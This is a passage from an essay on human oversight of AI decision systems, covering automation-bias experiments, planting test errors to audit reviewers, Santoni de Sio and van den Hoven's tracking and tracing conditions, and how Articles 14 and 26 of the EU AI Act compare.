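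Three other language models produced the rating, so the warning helped doctors by giving them a second machine to consult. A doctor who rejects advice because of a red light may not understand what is wrong with the advice. If software can identify the errors this well, a hospital might do better to correct the advice before any doctor sees it.

Training seems to help some people more than others. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice fairly well, while the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan did not, possibly because a cadet could check the answer by looking at the wing again, whereas a physician with a written case had to work through the diagnosis again. In support of this explanation, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found that the best remedies encourage people to check the output independently. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams also did better when the person and the AI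 handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is a correlation.

Experience of failure may also help supervisors. *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making* reports that participants in one experiment followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants, conducted shortly after the childcare scandal, found no such pattern. The paper suggests that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

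An agency can also monitor its supervisors. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes random audits, along with checks for officials who never overrule the system or who approve cases faster than anyone could read them. A low rate of overruling is ambiguous, because the machine may be right. Airports use a better method to test baggage screeners: they insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays and count how many the screeners spot. A benefit office could plant a few wrong recommendations among the real ones and remove them before they affected anyone. If reviewers caught 3 out of 20, the office would have the evidence that Green asks for, and it would count against relying on the review.

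### Two conditions for control

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control that does not require anyone to approve each decision. The first condition, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, *tracing*, is that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

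An implanted defibrillator can meet both conditions without anyone approving each shock. It does what it was implanted to do, which is to stop a lethal heart rhythm, and the cardiologist who chose it understands how it behaves. The British liver score did worse, even though a surgeon accepted or refused every organ, because its five-year cap worked against its designers' aim and at least one patient's doctors knew little about it.

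Engineers and auditors could test both the tracking and tracing conditions. To test tracking, they could add a playground to a satellite image of a proposed target and see whether the system's recommendation changes. To test tracing, they could ask the responsible officer to predict what the system will do in twenty unfamiliar cases. An officer who predicts no better than someone unfamiliar with the system does not understand it well enough.

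It is harder to say whose reasons count. Software that applied a standing allowance of 15 civilian deaths per junior militant would respond to the reasons of the commanders who set the allowance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean morally relevant reasons, but their definition cannot settle a dispute about which reasons are morally relevant. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related complaint that research on oversight usually centres on the system's operator. The operator's judgment is only part of what matters to someone affected by the decision.

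### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Its aims partly overlap with those of the two conditions.

| | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | At least one person involved in design or use understands the system | Overseers can understand its abilities and limits and interpret its output |
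| Power to intervene | Not required for each decision | Overseers can disregard or reverse the output and stop the system |
| Moral reasons | The system must respond to them | Not mentioned |
| Automation bias | Not mentioned | Overseers must be able to remain aware of it |
| Minimum time per decision | None | None |

Article 14 is therefore closer to tracing than to tracking. Other articles of the Act deal with risk management, data quality and accuracy, which affect how well a system responds to the facts. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Meaningful control depends on knowledge, authority and time. Article 26 covers the first two, but time has to be inferred from the word "effectively".

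The experiments make the provision on automation bias look weak. Planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had taken a course on evaluating AI output. Article 14 has a more demanding rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This would protect people better than a warning about bias, as long as the second person does not simply trust the first.

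The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to an army's target list. It does cover software that decides on public benefits, scores people for credit or ranks patients in emergency triage. The postponement moved the start of the obligations for these stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the obligations start on 2 August 2028, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA. Benefit offices and hospitals in the EU therefore have at least a year to test whether their reviewers catch planted errors before the law requires effective oversight.
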